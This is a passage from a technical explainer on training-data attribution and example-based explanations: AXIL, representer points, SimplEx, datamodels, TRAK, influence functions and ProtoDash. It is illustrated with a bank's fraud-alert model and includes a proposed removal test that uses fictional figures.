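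| Stage | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 3 | Weight of 4 | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | €800 |
| After the first tree | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | €500 |
| After the second tree | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | €300 |
| After the third tree | 9/16 | 5/16 | 3/16 | −1/16 | €150 |

The weights add up to one at every stage, but transfer 4 ends with a negative weight. A larger loss on transfer 4 raises the prediction for transfer 2, because the two share a leaf in the second tree. This lowers transfer 2's residual, and the third tree passes part of the reduction on to transfer 1. The negative weight is correct, but it isn't a degree of similarity, and a display of vote shares can't sensibly show it.

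A complete matrix for a million training cases would take up 8 terabytes. Geertsema and Lu avoid building it by working backwards through the trees from a single prediction. With ten million training cases and 100 trees, their program calculated the weights for ten predictions in 121 seconds.

### What AXIL weights say about retraining

An AXIL weight is the amount by which the prediction would change if a training label rose by one and every tree kept the same leaves. It does not measure the effect of removing the case and retraining the model. For example, if a single tree has a leaf with ten training cases, all frauds, each has a weight of 0.1. Relabelling one as legitimate would lower the leaf's score from 1 to 0.9, but removing it would leave nine frauds and a score of 1. Retraining could also change the rules that define the leaf.

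Geertsema and Lu tested whether training cases with large weights affect a prediction when the model is retrained without them. On 20 datasets with numerical labels, they ranked the training cases by the absolute size of their weights for a given prediction. They then removed the top 0.1% to 2%, retrained the model and measured how far that prediction moved.

AXIL produced the largest average change on 14 of the 20 datasets. On four of the others it was statistically tied with the best method, and on two it did worse. But it was significantly better than every other method on only five datasets, so most of its 14 leads were narrow. Its clearest advantage was on passenger data from the *Titanic*, where removing AXIL's top cases moved predictions by 14.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for the next-best method and 1.3 for random removal.

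The rivals did worse on changes to labels. BoostIn adds up how strongly the gradients of two cases agree during training. When the trees stayed fixed, its predicted changes had an average correlation of only about 0.28 with the actual changes. TREX, which builds and explains a simpler substitute for the boosted model, averaged 0.67. AXIL scored 1 on every dataset because the test measures the quantity that AXIL calculates.

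### Why the usual boosted classifiers have no such weights

AXIL works for squared error, but most boosted fraud classifiers minimise log loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving the true class a low probability. These models work with log-odds and convert them into a probability at the end. If *m* of the *N* training cases are frauds, every prediction starts at

log(*m*/(*N* − *m*)).

Geertsema and Lu prove that fixed weights on the labels cannot produce this starting value. The starting value depends only on the number of frauds, *m*, not on which cases are frauds, so every label would need the same weight *c*, and the starting value would be *c* times *m*. With 101 training cases and one fraud, the starting value is log(1/100) = −4.6, so *c* would have to be −4.6. With 100 frauds it is +4.6, which requires a different *c*, 0.046. Later trees could restore exact weights only if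 they happened to cancel the discrepancy.

Boosting also loses its exact weights if it minimises absolute error, or if it uses an L1 penalty, which sets small leaf values to zero. An L2 penalty keeps the weights exact because it shrinks all leaf values by a formula linear in the residuals. A bank that wants exact weights could therefore train a boosted model with squared error on labels of 0 and 1. It would have to accept some scores below 0 or above 1, and check whether the model still catches as many frauds.

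A neural network's predictions are generally not weighted sums of its training labels, because the network multiplies parameters together. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. If a training step adjusts both parameters in proportion to a label *y*, their product contains a *y*² term, which no fixed weight on *y* can reproduce. A curved activation function causes the same problem even when training adjusts only one parameter.

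Geertsema and Lu turn this argument into a proof for what they call ordinary neural networks, a class meant to cover standard training of the whole network. Their definition of the class already requires that later training steps do not cancel the curvature, so the proof is less impressive than it sounds. Still, exact cancellation is very unlikely to happen by accident in a real network. A network can have exact weights if training keeps the hidden layers fixed and fits only a linear final layer with squared error.

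For other differentiable models, one can calculate how a prediction responds to a very small change in each training label. Geertsema and Lu show that AXIL weights are the special case where this response is constant. How well the response describes the effect of larger changes, such as relabelling a fraud as legitimate, is an open question.

### Networks that predict from weighted cases

A developer can also build the weighted sum into a network from the start. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, keep the layers that produce an embedding but replace the usual softmax output with a vote among all the training cases:

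*P*(fraud) = Σ *w*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = exp(−‖*h* − *h*ⱼ‖²).

Here *h* and *h*ⱼ are the embeddings of the query and of past case *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. The weighting is Gaussian with a fixed bandwidth, which doesn't need tuning because the network can spread its embeddings out or pull them together. During training, the network predicts each case in a small batch from the labels of the others and adjusts its parameters to improve those predictions.

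On eight of nine datasets, this classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same size. The exception was Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest cover on a piece of land. The table shows four of the datasets. Its last two columns give the share of test cases where a vote among only the nearest training cases picks the same class as the full model.

| Dataset | Accuracy with softmax | Accuracy with weighted cases | Agreement, 5 nearest | Agreement, 100 nearest |
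|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 98% | 99% |
| Adult | 85.1% | 85.0% | 91% | 96% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 86.9% | 86.6% | 84% | 89% |
| Covertype | 77.4% | 76.0% | 77% | 83% |

On Covertype, a screen showing five neighbours would suggest a different class from the model's prediction in 23% of cases. This happens because the model predicts from more neighbours than the screen shows.

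Here too, a low total weight before normalisation is a warning. In a dataset of clothing pictures, the model correctly recognised a pair of wide-legged trousers, but even the nearest training images had low weights because most trousers in the data had narrow legs. Card and colleagues turn this total into a credibility score by comparing it with the totals for calibration cases, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does with its counts.

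They acknowledge that it is still hard to explain why the network gives a particular case a high weight. The analyst can see that transfer A contributed 0.31 to the score, but not which features put A close to the query.

The wrapper-box method instead puts a simpler classifier on the embeddings of an already trained network. *Interpretable by Design* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) tested k-NN, decision trees, support vector machines and a cluster-based method with three language models, on detecting toxic speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Depending on the dataset, 12% to 27% of the comparisons with the original model showed a statistically significant difference, some favouring the original model and others the simpler classifier.

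Some of the simpler classifiers don't produce useful lists of cases. A support vector machine depends on a fixed set of training cases near its decision boundary, so every query would get the same list. With k-NN, a program can show every neighbour that votes if *k* is small. If it shows only some of them, Su and colleagues suggest it could choose neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction. This avoids confusing people but hides the disagreement that might have alerted them to a mistake.

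Su and colleagues do not present the simpler classifier as an approximation of the network. If the bank still used the original network to make its decisions and showed these neighbours beside them, Dodge's objection would apply again.

### Representer points

In 2018 Chih-Kuan Yeh and three colleagues found a different way to divide a network's prediction among its training cases. Their method, representer points, divides the raw score, which is the output before softmax or a similar function turns it into a probability. It requires an L2 penalty on the last layer's parameters, and training must have reached a point where the gradient is zero.

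For a two-class network trained with log loss, setting the gradient of the last layer to zero gives

raw score = Σ (*y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)(*f*ⱼ · *f*)/(2*cN*).

Here *f* and *f*ⱼ are the last-layer embeddings of the query and the training case, *p*ⱼ is the fraud probability that the model gives the training case, *N* is the number of training cases, and *c* is the strength of the penalty.

This is a sum over training cases, but each case contributes its residual, *y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ, rather than its label. A past fraud the model scores at 0.99 has a residual of 0.01, while one it scores at 0.10 has a residual of 0.90. If their embeddings are equally similar to the query's, the second contributes 90 times as much. The top of the list will therefore tend to contain cases the model fits poorly, as with the gradient dot products that Hanawa and colleagues tested. An analyst might mistake these cases for the most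 typical precedents.

The formula can also fail badly when its conditions do not hold. In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) used it to reconstruct the outputs of two networks. They measured the fit by *R*², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. It was about −7 for a network that recognised handwritten digits and −66 million for one that predicted deaths from prostate cancer. The test was unfavourable to the formula, which needs the whole training set, because it used only 1,000 digits or 100 patients.

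### Mixing the model's outputs with SimplEx

Crabbé and colleagues proposed SimplEx as an alternative. The user chooses a set of reference cases, called the corpus, and SimplEx searches for nonnegative weights that sum to one and bring the weighted average of the corpus embeddings as close as possible to the query's embedding. If the last layer is linear, the same weighted average of the corpus cases' raw scores approximates the query's raw score.

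Suppose SimplEx gives two past transfers weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the network's raw scores for them are 2.0 and −0.5. The mixture has a raw score of 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 73%. This calculation doesn't use the recorded outcomes, so the first transfer would contribute the same amount even if it had turned out to be legitimate. SimplEx therefore relates a prediction to the model's scores for other cases, and the analyst also needs the outcomes to see whether the model was right about those cases.

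On the cancer and digit data, mixtures of about five cases reproduced both the embeddings and the raw scores almost perfectly. Averages of the nearest neighbours fitted less well and got worse as *k* grew, because they had to include irrelevant cases, which SimplEx can give a weight of zero.

The corpus residual is the distance between the query's embedding and the best mixture. A large residual means no mixture of the chosen cases resembles the query. Crabbé and colleagues trained a network on American prostate cancer patients and used an American corpus to explain its predictions for 100 American and 100 British patients. The British patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. Ranking all 200 patients by residual picked out the British ones more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods did.

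In another example, the network made a wrong prediction about a British patient. The explanation drawn from the American corpus was reassuring, because the network had classified all the similar patients in it correctly. In the explanation drawn from the British corpus, the network had misclassified the most important patient, which would have given a British doctor reason to doubt the prediction.

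The two explanations described the same prediction by the same network, which used neither corpus when making it. A good reconstruction shows where the query lies among the chosen cases in the network's internal representation, but not that the network computed its score by mixing them.

### When a stand-in is as accurate as the network

Dong and colleagues' method, EBE-DNN, takes embeddings from one layer of a trained network and predicts by an unweighted vote among the nearest training images. They tested it with each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a common image network, on three datasets.

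The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did. For handwritten digits and clothing, the middle layers gave the best results, and k-NN was often more accurate than the network. On CIFAR-10, k-NN matched the network's accuracy when it used embeddings from layers 16 and 19 but did much worse with layer 15. The neighbours also depended on the layer. For a picture of a blue car, the early layers retrieved images with similar colours, the middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, and the deepest layers retrieved vehicles that sometimes looked quite different.

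Accuracy cannot establish Dong and colleagues' conclusion that their method gives a transparent view of how the network makes decisions, because two equally accurate classifiers can disagree. If two fraud classifiers each judge 900 of 1,000 transfers correctly but make their mistakes on different transfers, they disagree on 200. Where k-NN was more accurate than the network, the two must have given different answers for some images. Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy finds the best classifier, which may not be the best description of the network.

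A better check is to report how often the two predictions match on individual cases. When fraud is rare, the comparison should focus on the alerts. Suppose the network and the k-NN stand-in each flag 100 of 10,000 transfers, and both flag 50 of the same transfers. They agree on 99% of all transfers, but the stand-in reproduces only half of the network's alerts. Comparing scores is stricter still, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 may both count as fraud.

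A stand-in could agree with the network on every past case and still rely on different features. Suppose that all the large transfers in the test data happened at night. A network that responds only to the amount and a stand-in that responds only to the hour could agree on all of them, but would disagree about a large transfer at noon. The developer can look for such differences by creating transfers that separate the two features. These tests can expose a bad stand-in, but they cannot prove that a good one works like the network, because some combinations will always be untested.

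Searching on the network's own embeddings makes it more likely that the search and the prediction share a basis, and such a search may well pass the model randomisation test. But the later layers can use those embeddings in a way that doesn't depend on the distances between them. The network's output could be unaffected by a direction in which two embeddings differ greatly, or depend strongly on one in which they hardly differ.

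### Cases that the model looks up for each prediction

Some models retrieve labelled cases at prediction time and use them as inputs. Su and colleagues mention a 2017 network that uses embeddings of both the new input and its nearest neighbours. A bank could do something similar with a language model by putting five closed complaints and their outcomes into the prompt along with a new complaint.

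These models need not compute a weighted sum of labels, so the similarity weights from the search may have little to do with how much each case affects the answer. The model could rely mainly on the fourth case, or ignore all five and use what it learned in training. But the cases are part of the input, so the bank can test their effect without retraining. If the score is 0.87 with transfer A and 0.79 without it, A raised the score by 0.08 with the other four present. The bank can also change A's label and run the model again to see whether it used the label or only the description.

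The program should not fetch a replacement for A during this test, because the change in the score would reflect both removing A and adding another case. As with retraining, removing one of two near-copies might change nothing, while removing both could lower the score a lot. Five cases have only 32 subsets, so the bank can test them all for an important decision. If the model gives varying answers to the same prompt, each subset needs several runs.

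Keeping cases outside the model also makes corrections easier. If an investigator finds that A was legitimate, the bank can change its label in the case base, and the next prediction will use the new label. In a deep weighted averaging classifier, the same correction changes A's vote immediately, but the embeddings still reflect training on the wrong label. A model that retrieves A may also have trained on it, in which case deleting A from the case base does not remove the effect of that training on the model's parameters.

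## Would the prediction change if the neighbours were removed from training?

The direct test of a neighbour's training influence, retraining without it and comparing the query's scores, also works for groups. For any set *R* of training cases,

effect of *R* = average score after training on all cases − average score after training without *R*.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) call this a data counterfactual in *Datamodels*. If *R* contains a single case, the test is called leave-one-out. The formula uses averages because training usually involves chance, so the same data can produce somewhat different models. The exact weights for boosted trees cannot replace this test, because Geertsema and Lu calculate them with the trees' rules held fixed.

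### A distant case that matters more than the neighbours

A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two classes. Suppose the bank's transfers have only one feature, with legitimate transfers at 0 and 1 and frauds at 3, 8 and 9. The gap runs from 1 to 3, so the boundary is at 2. By convention, the cases at the edges of the gap score −1 and +1, so the score at any point *x* is *x* − 2. A query at 8.5 therefore scores 6.5, and its nearest neighbours are the frauds at 8 and 9.

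| Frauds deleted before retraining | Boundary | Score at 8.5 | Score at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 8 and 9 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.14 | −0.14 |
| 3 and 8 | 5 | 0.88 | −0.25 |

Deleting both neighbours changes nothing, because neither is at the edge of the gap. Deleting the fraud at 3, which is 5.5 away from the query, widens the gap so that it runs from 1 to 8. The boundary moves to 4.5, the score now rises by only 2/7 per unit, and the query's score falls to 4 × 2/7 = 1.14.

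For a query at 4, the same fraud at 3 is the nearest neighbour, and deleting it reverses the prediction. Deleting a close neighbour can therefore reverse the prediction or have no effect on it, and which of these happens cannot be predicted from the neighbour's distance to the query.

### Ten copies of one fraud

If there are ten identical frauds at 3 instead of one, deleting any one of them leaves the boundary at 2, so leave-one-out gives each an effect of zero. Deleting all ten moves the boundary to 4.5, which changes the prediction for the query at 4 from fraud to legitimate. Adding up the ten separate effects gives zero and misses this change.

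The table contains a milder example. Deleting the fraud at 8 has no effect while the fraud at 3 is present, but lowers the score at 8.5 from 1.14 to 0.88 after the fraud at 3 is deleted. In general, the effect of deleting a group is not the sum of the effects of deleting each member alone.

The bank therefore has to choose which files to remove based on what it wants to know. If an investigator finds an error in one old file, the bank can retrain without that file and check whether the model still raises the alert. If the bank wants to know whether the model learned from a fraud ring's forty payments to flag such transfers, it has to remove all forty together and retrain.

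### Differences between training runs

A neural network usually starts training from random parameters and processes the cases in random order. Suppose that this randomness alone makes the query's fraud score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the bank trains one model with transfer A and one without it, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07 even if A has no effect on the score.

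With *n* independent runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.05 × √(2/*n*), or 0.016 for 20 runs. Twenty runs are therefore enough to detect a group that changes the score by 0.10. If a single case changes the score by 0.002, the bank would need 5,000 runs of each kind for the effect to reach two standard errors.

Ilyas and colleagues trained up to 20 models on each reduced training set, which greatly reduced the unexplained variation in their results. Another way to reduce this variation is to pair the runs. For a leave-one-out test, *LoRIF* (2026) chose 50 training passages at random and used 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training). For each seed, it trained one language model on all the data and 50 models with one passage missing, all with the same starting parameters and order of passages. This took 2,550 training runs for a training set of only 1,024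 passages.

Averaging also means that the result describes the models this training procedure tends to produce, rather than the one model that gave the score of 0.87. If the bank's model scored the query unusually high because of its random seed, no training case is responsible for that part of the score.

### Estimating the effect with influence functions

Retraining for every case usually takes too much computation, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result. One is to use influence functions, which come from robust statistics and which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Influence functions estimate the effect of giving a training case very slightly less weight, and that estimate is then extended to removing the case.

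The calculation starts with the gradient of the loss on the training case, which shows how that case pulls on the model's parameters. The next step is to work out how far the parameters would move if that pull weakened. This depends on the Hessian *H*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small change in pull moves the parameters a long way. Finally, the gradient of the loss on the query converts this movement into a change in the query's loss. With *n* training cases, the result is

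estimated rise in the query's loss = ∇*L*(query) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(training case) / *n*.

A positive value means that removing the case would make the model less confident in its prediction, and a negative value means the opposite. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text classifiers and rescales the scores across the training set. Rescaled scores can rank the cases, but they no longer measure how much the loss would change.

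The influence estimate can be quite good for removing one training case but much too small for removing several. Suppose a model trained with squared error gives every transfer the same score, the share of frauds in its training set. If five of its ten training cases are frauds, that score is 0.5. The estimated fall from removing one fraud is (1 − 0.5)/10 = 0.05, close to the true fall of 0.056 (from 0.5 to 4/9). For all five frauds, the estimates add up to a fall of 0.25, but a model trained without them would give every transfer a score of zero, so the true fall is 0.5.

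Deep networks add other problems. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Researchers rarely train deep networks that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Adjusting the Hessian makes the calculation possible, but the paper notes, citing earlier work, that the result no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. Calculating the Hessian exactly is also impractical for a large network, so every practical method approximates it.

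### Learning the effect from many retrained models

Ilyas and colleagues took a more direct approach. They trained models on thousands of random subsets of the training data and looked for patterns in the results. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a query's score from the list of cases in the training set:

predicted score = *θ*₀ + sum of *θ*ⱼ over the cases *j* in the subset.

To build one, they drew random halves of the training data, trained a network on each, and recorded its margin on the query. The margin is the raw score for the correct class minus the highest raw score for any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction. They then used linear regression to find the weights *θ*ⱼ that best predicted the margins. Because a prediction probably depends on only some of the training cases, they added a penalty on large weights, which set many of them to zero.

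The datamodels for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, required training 300,000 small networks this way. One machine with eight graphics processors could train about 40,000 a day. The same networks were used for every query, since each can score any number of images. On new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual average margins. They also predicted the effects of deleting specific groups of images, with a correlation of 0.96.

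The size of the subsets affects how datamodels treat copies. If the training set contains ten copies of a fraud, only about one in a thousand random halves of the data omits all ten, so the regression has almost no examples of what happens without them. About 35% of random tenths omit all ten. In a simulation by Ilyas and colleagues, smaller subsets were better at revealing the effects of large groups, and larger subsets were better for small groups. But a network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 was only 71.6% accurate, compared with 93.0% for one trained on all of it, so its predictions may not reflect how the full model behaves.

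### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) presents a five-step method meant to be nearly as reliable as datamodels while requiring far fewer trained models.

1. Approximate the network by a linear model near its final parameters. The network then behaves like logistic regression, with each case's gradient in place of its features.
2. Compress the gradients with a random projection. A network may have millions of parameters, but a few thousand random combinations of them preserve the dot products between gradients well.
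3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of removing a case from logistic regression.
4. Repeat the calculation for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the others slightly, since most of the small ones are probably noise.

If *g* is the compressed gradient for the query, *g*ⱼ the one for training case *j*, and *G* the matrix of all the training cases' compressed gradients, the third step gives

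score of case *j* = *g* · (*G*ᵀ*G*)⁻¹*g*ⱼ × (1 − *p*ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ is the probability that the network gives to the case's correct class. A past fraud that the model scores at 0.99 therefore counts for very little, much as it does with representer points. The averaging in the fourth step reduces the differences between random seeds, and the random subsets help with duplicates because some of the networks train on only one copy.

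Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score to compare methods. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. For each method, they predicted a network's output on a query by adding up the method's scores for the cases that network was trained on. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

By this measure, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels with roughly a hundredth of the computation. Park and colleagues also compared individual scores on CIFAR-10 with those from datamodels. The correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks and 0.03 for influence functions. It was zero for TracIn, which adds up the dot products of two cases' gradients at several points during training.

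TRAK needs gradients, so the bank could use it on a neural network but not on an ordinary random forest. Datamodels work with any model that the bank can feasibly retrain many times.

### What happened when researchers deleted the neighbours

The estimates these methods produce can be checked by deleting the training cases they select and retraining. Ilyas and colleagues did this for test images in CIFAR-10, deleting between 10 and 1,280 training images chosen separately for each test image. They then estimated the smallest set of training images whose deletion would make the network misclassify the test image on average.

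Deleting fewer than 40 training images chosen by datamodels was enough to reverse the prediction for 20% of the test images, and deleting 250 or fewer was enough for about half. The researchers also chose images by TracIn, influence functions, embedding distance, and random selection from the same class. Even the best of these methods needed more than 600 deletions to reverse 20% of the predictions. TracIn had the largest effects, followed by embedding distance. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged influence functions, because the researchers calculated them only for the network's last layer.

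The choice of embedding matters a great deal, so this result is weaker evidence against judging influence by similarity than it looks. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) used a network trained on the photographs without labels. For each test image, they searched only its own class and ranked the images by training a simple linear classifier to separate the test image from the rest of the class, which emphasises whatever is unusual about it. They tested 100 images and trained five networks on each reduced training set.

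| Method for choosing images | Predictions reversed by up to 1,280 deletions | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, one network | 55% | 0.08 |
| TRAK, 20 networks | 28% | 0.15 |
| Datamodels, 10,000 networks | 31% | 0.24 |

The neighbours were easily the best of the three methods at reversing predictions and the worst at predicting the effects of random subsets. Reversing a prediction only requires finding a group of images that strongly support it, while predicting the effect of a random subset also requires estimating the influence of thousands of other images, including those that work against the prediction. An analyst's question about what an alert depends on is closer to the problem of reversing a prediction.

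Datamodels built from 300,000 networks were still better than the neighbours at choosing which images to delete. But the neighbours did nearly as well when Singla and colleagues changed labels instead of deleting images. Changing fewer than 30 labels reversed 47% of the predictions when the images were chosen by similarity, 50% when they were chosen by datamodels, and 20% when they were chosen by TRAK with 100 networks.

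Embeddings from a network trained on the labels did worse, which helps explain the earlier result. The gradient cosine ranked between the two kinds of embedding overall, but was the most effective of the three when fewer than 200 images were deleted. A similarity measure designed to match human judgment brought no improvement.

Singla and colleagues chose neighbours using a network that had no connection with the classifier, so this measure would fail the model randomisation test. A measure can therefore find training cases that affect a model's predictions without using that model, presumably because different networks learn similar things from similar images. When Singla and colleagues repeated the deletions with MobileNetV2, the neighbours did better than TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels with 50,000, both of which used scores calculated for the original network.

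CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so deleting 1,280 images from one class removes about a quarter of it. A deletion that large could weaken the prediction even if the images were chosen at random, which is why Ilyas and colleagues' comparison with random images from the same class is important.

Neighbours did less well in an experiment by Park and colleagues with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. For each of 100 picture-caption pairs, they deleted 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The similarity between the picture and caption embeddings fell by 0.36 when the deleted examples were chosen with TRAK and by 0.11 when they were the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own embeddings. Deleting examples chosen with TracIn had no significant effect. For one pair, the nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar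 bear, had a negative TRAK score, so it probably made the match worse.

Park and colleagues found an even clearer difference between resemblance and influence in a language model that had learned facts from short texts. BM25, a search method based on shared words, was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. But deleting the texts BM25 selected lowered the model's accuracy on the facts by only 10%, and deleting the texts labelled as stating them lowered it by 12%, while deleting the texts TRAK selected lowered it by 34%.

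One possible explanation is that the model combined several texts. It could work out which country has the largest pyramid from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt, although neither states the answer. The model may also have learned from grammatical patterns, for example by inferring "Korean" from a sentence about a Bulgarian.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

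Influence functions have a mixed record in recent work on language models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical construction. They kept the test sentences that only the first model handled correctly. The removed sentences were very likely responsible for these successes, so a good method should rank them near the top.

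The results depended heavily on the construction. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, whereas BM25 found sentences with the construction every time. For facts about the world, influence functions reached at most 35%.

Even these figures depended on having an incorrect version of each correct sentence, and a bank would have no equivalent. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on the incorrect one. For two of the four constructions, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough.

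The method may be right to rank a sentence highly even if it lacks the construction. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might well help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The researchers did not delete the highest-ranked sentences and retrain, so we can't tell from the experiment how influential those sentences were. They also trained only one model of each kind at each size, so chance may have affected the results.

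According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence estimates for large language models correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant training data makes attribution less accurate, as the example with ten copies suggests. It also reports that simple search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

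The evidence on image generators is also divided. For each of 60 generated pictures, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) deleted 1,000 training images, retrained the generator and produced the picture again. Deleting images chosen by the similarity of small patches changed the pictures more than deleting images chosen at random, by whole-image similarity, or by a gradient-based method related to TRAK. But *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) notes that training images similar to the output in a standard embedding may not affect it. In *GUDA* (2026), similarity was sometimes competitive at ranking groups of training images by influence, but usually worse at identifying the most influential group.

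Similarity is therefore a reasonable first guess about influence, especially for images, but its reliability varies too much between models and datasets for a bank to rely on it without testing. None of these experiments used bank transfer records, so the bank would have to run its own.

### A removal test for the bank

The bank should choose the alerts before looking at any neighbours. A random sample of 50 would do for a start, preferably with some false alarms and some alerts that barely crossed the threshold. For each alert, the program selects the five transfers shown on the screen and a larger group, such as the 200 nearest. When it removes the selected transfers from the training set, it should also remove any near-copies, which may otherwise hide the effect of the removal.

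Each deletion should be compared with a random deletion of the same number of transfers, with the same mix of labels. Deleting 200 frauds lowers most fraud scores a little because fewer frauds remain. In experiments on image generators, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that even random deletions reduced the similarity between the original and regenerated pictures by about 2% to 3%. If possible, the random transfers should also come from the same period as the neighbours, since deleting only recent cases could make the model out of date.

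The bank then retrains every version with the same settings and random seeds. If it rebalances its data, it should keep the same sample of legitimate transfers apart from the deletions. For the €4,800 transfer, ten runs of each version might give these fictional results.

| Transfers deleted | Average score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | – |
| The five on the screen | 0.86 | 0.01 |
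| Five at random, same labels | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| The 200 nearest | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 200 at random, same labels | 0.84 | 0.03 |

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and pairing the seeds does not help, each fall has a standard error of about 0.02. The fall of 0.01 from removing the five neighbours could easily be due to chance. Removing the 200 nearest transfers lowered the score by 0.26 more than removing the random ones did, which is far too much to be due to chance. The bank could say that the model learned to flag this transfer largely from similar past transfers, but not that it learned this from the five on the screen. If removing the 200 nearest had lowered the score by only 0.03, there would be no evidence that they mattered more than any others.

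One random group may happen to contain an influential case, so it is better to use several. The bank should compare raw scores as well as probabilities, because probabilities hardly move near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 changes the log-odds by 1.1, while a fall from 0.87 to 0.85 changes them by less than 0.2.

With one random group for each deletion, 50 alerts require 200 reduced training sets. Training the model ten times on each set and ten times on the full data makes 2,010 runs. If each run takes a minute, that is about a day and a half on one machine. A bank with a slower model can test fewer alerts, but it should keep the repeated runs and the controls.

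For an important alert, the bank can also search for the smallest group of neighbours whose removal reverses the prediction. Singla and colleagues did this by bisection, first deleting the largest group, then halving the number of neighbours deleted if the prediction changed and increasing it if it did not. They tested seven sizes with five runs each, which took 35 training runs per image. The result is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest group, since a smaller, untested group might also reverse the prediction.

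## Do the features that neighbours share explain the prediction?

Retraining takes time, so most people who look at similar cases instead take whatever the cases have in common to be the reason for the prediction. The search behind the fraud screen looked for past transfers made at a similar time to the new one, and all five it found took place between 1.50 and 4.10 in the morning. An analyst might well conclude that the hour made the new transfer suspicious, but the five would share the hour even if the model didn't use it.

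A tutorial for IBM's open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360 contains two examples of this mistake. The tutorial explains credit decisions to a loan officer, and it includes the code and data, so anyone can check its conclusions.

### The tutorial's model and data

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the toolkit, describes a hypothetical loan officer reviewing a model's recommendation to approve a customer called Alice. The officer gains confidence by looking at similar people whom the model also approved.

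The tutorial applies this idea to 10,459 applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans against the value of a house. FICO, a credit-scoring company, released the data. Each application has 23 features from the applicant's credit report. The label is "Bad" if the person fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account, and "Good" otherwise.

The model is a neural network with only ten hidden units. It classifies about 72.2% of the test cases correctly, while always predicting "Bad" would be correct about 52% of the time. The tutorial treats "Good" as approval and "Bad" as rejection, but the label depends on payments made after the account opened, so everyone in the data apparently received credit. A "rejected" applicant here is someone the model predicts will be seriously late on payments.

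### How ProtoDash chooses and weights cases

The tutorial finds similar applicants with ProtoDash, an algorithm by Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017). ProtoDash selects a few weighted cases that together resemble a target, which can be a whole dataset or a single query. It measures the mismatch by maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap that any function from a chosen family can produce between its averages over two sets. A kernel *k*(*a*, *b*), which expresses how similar two cases are, determines the family. For a single query *x* and selected cases *y*ⱼ with weights *w*ⱼ, the squared discrepancy is

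*k*(*x*, *x*) − 2 Σ *w*ⱼ*k*(*x*, *y*ⱼ) + Σ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

The second term reduces the discrepancy when the selected cases resemble the query, and the third increases it when those cases resemble each other. The weights cannot be negative, which makes them easier to interpret.

Trying every possible set of five cases would take too long, so ProtoDash builds the set greedily, one case at a time.

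1. Select the case most similar to the query.
2. Find the weights that minimise the discrepancy for the cases selected so far.
3. For each remaining case, subtract its weighted similarity to the selected cases from its similarity to the query, and add the case with the highest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough cases.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues proved that this procedure achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible reduction in discrepancy. The fraction depends on the kernel and the data.

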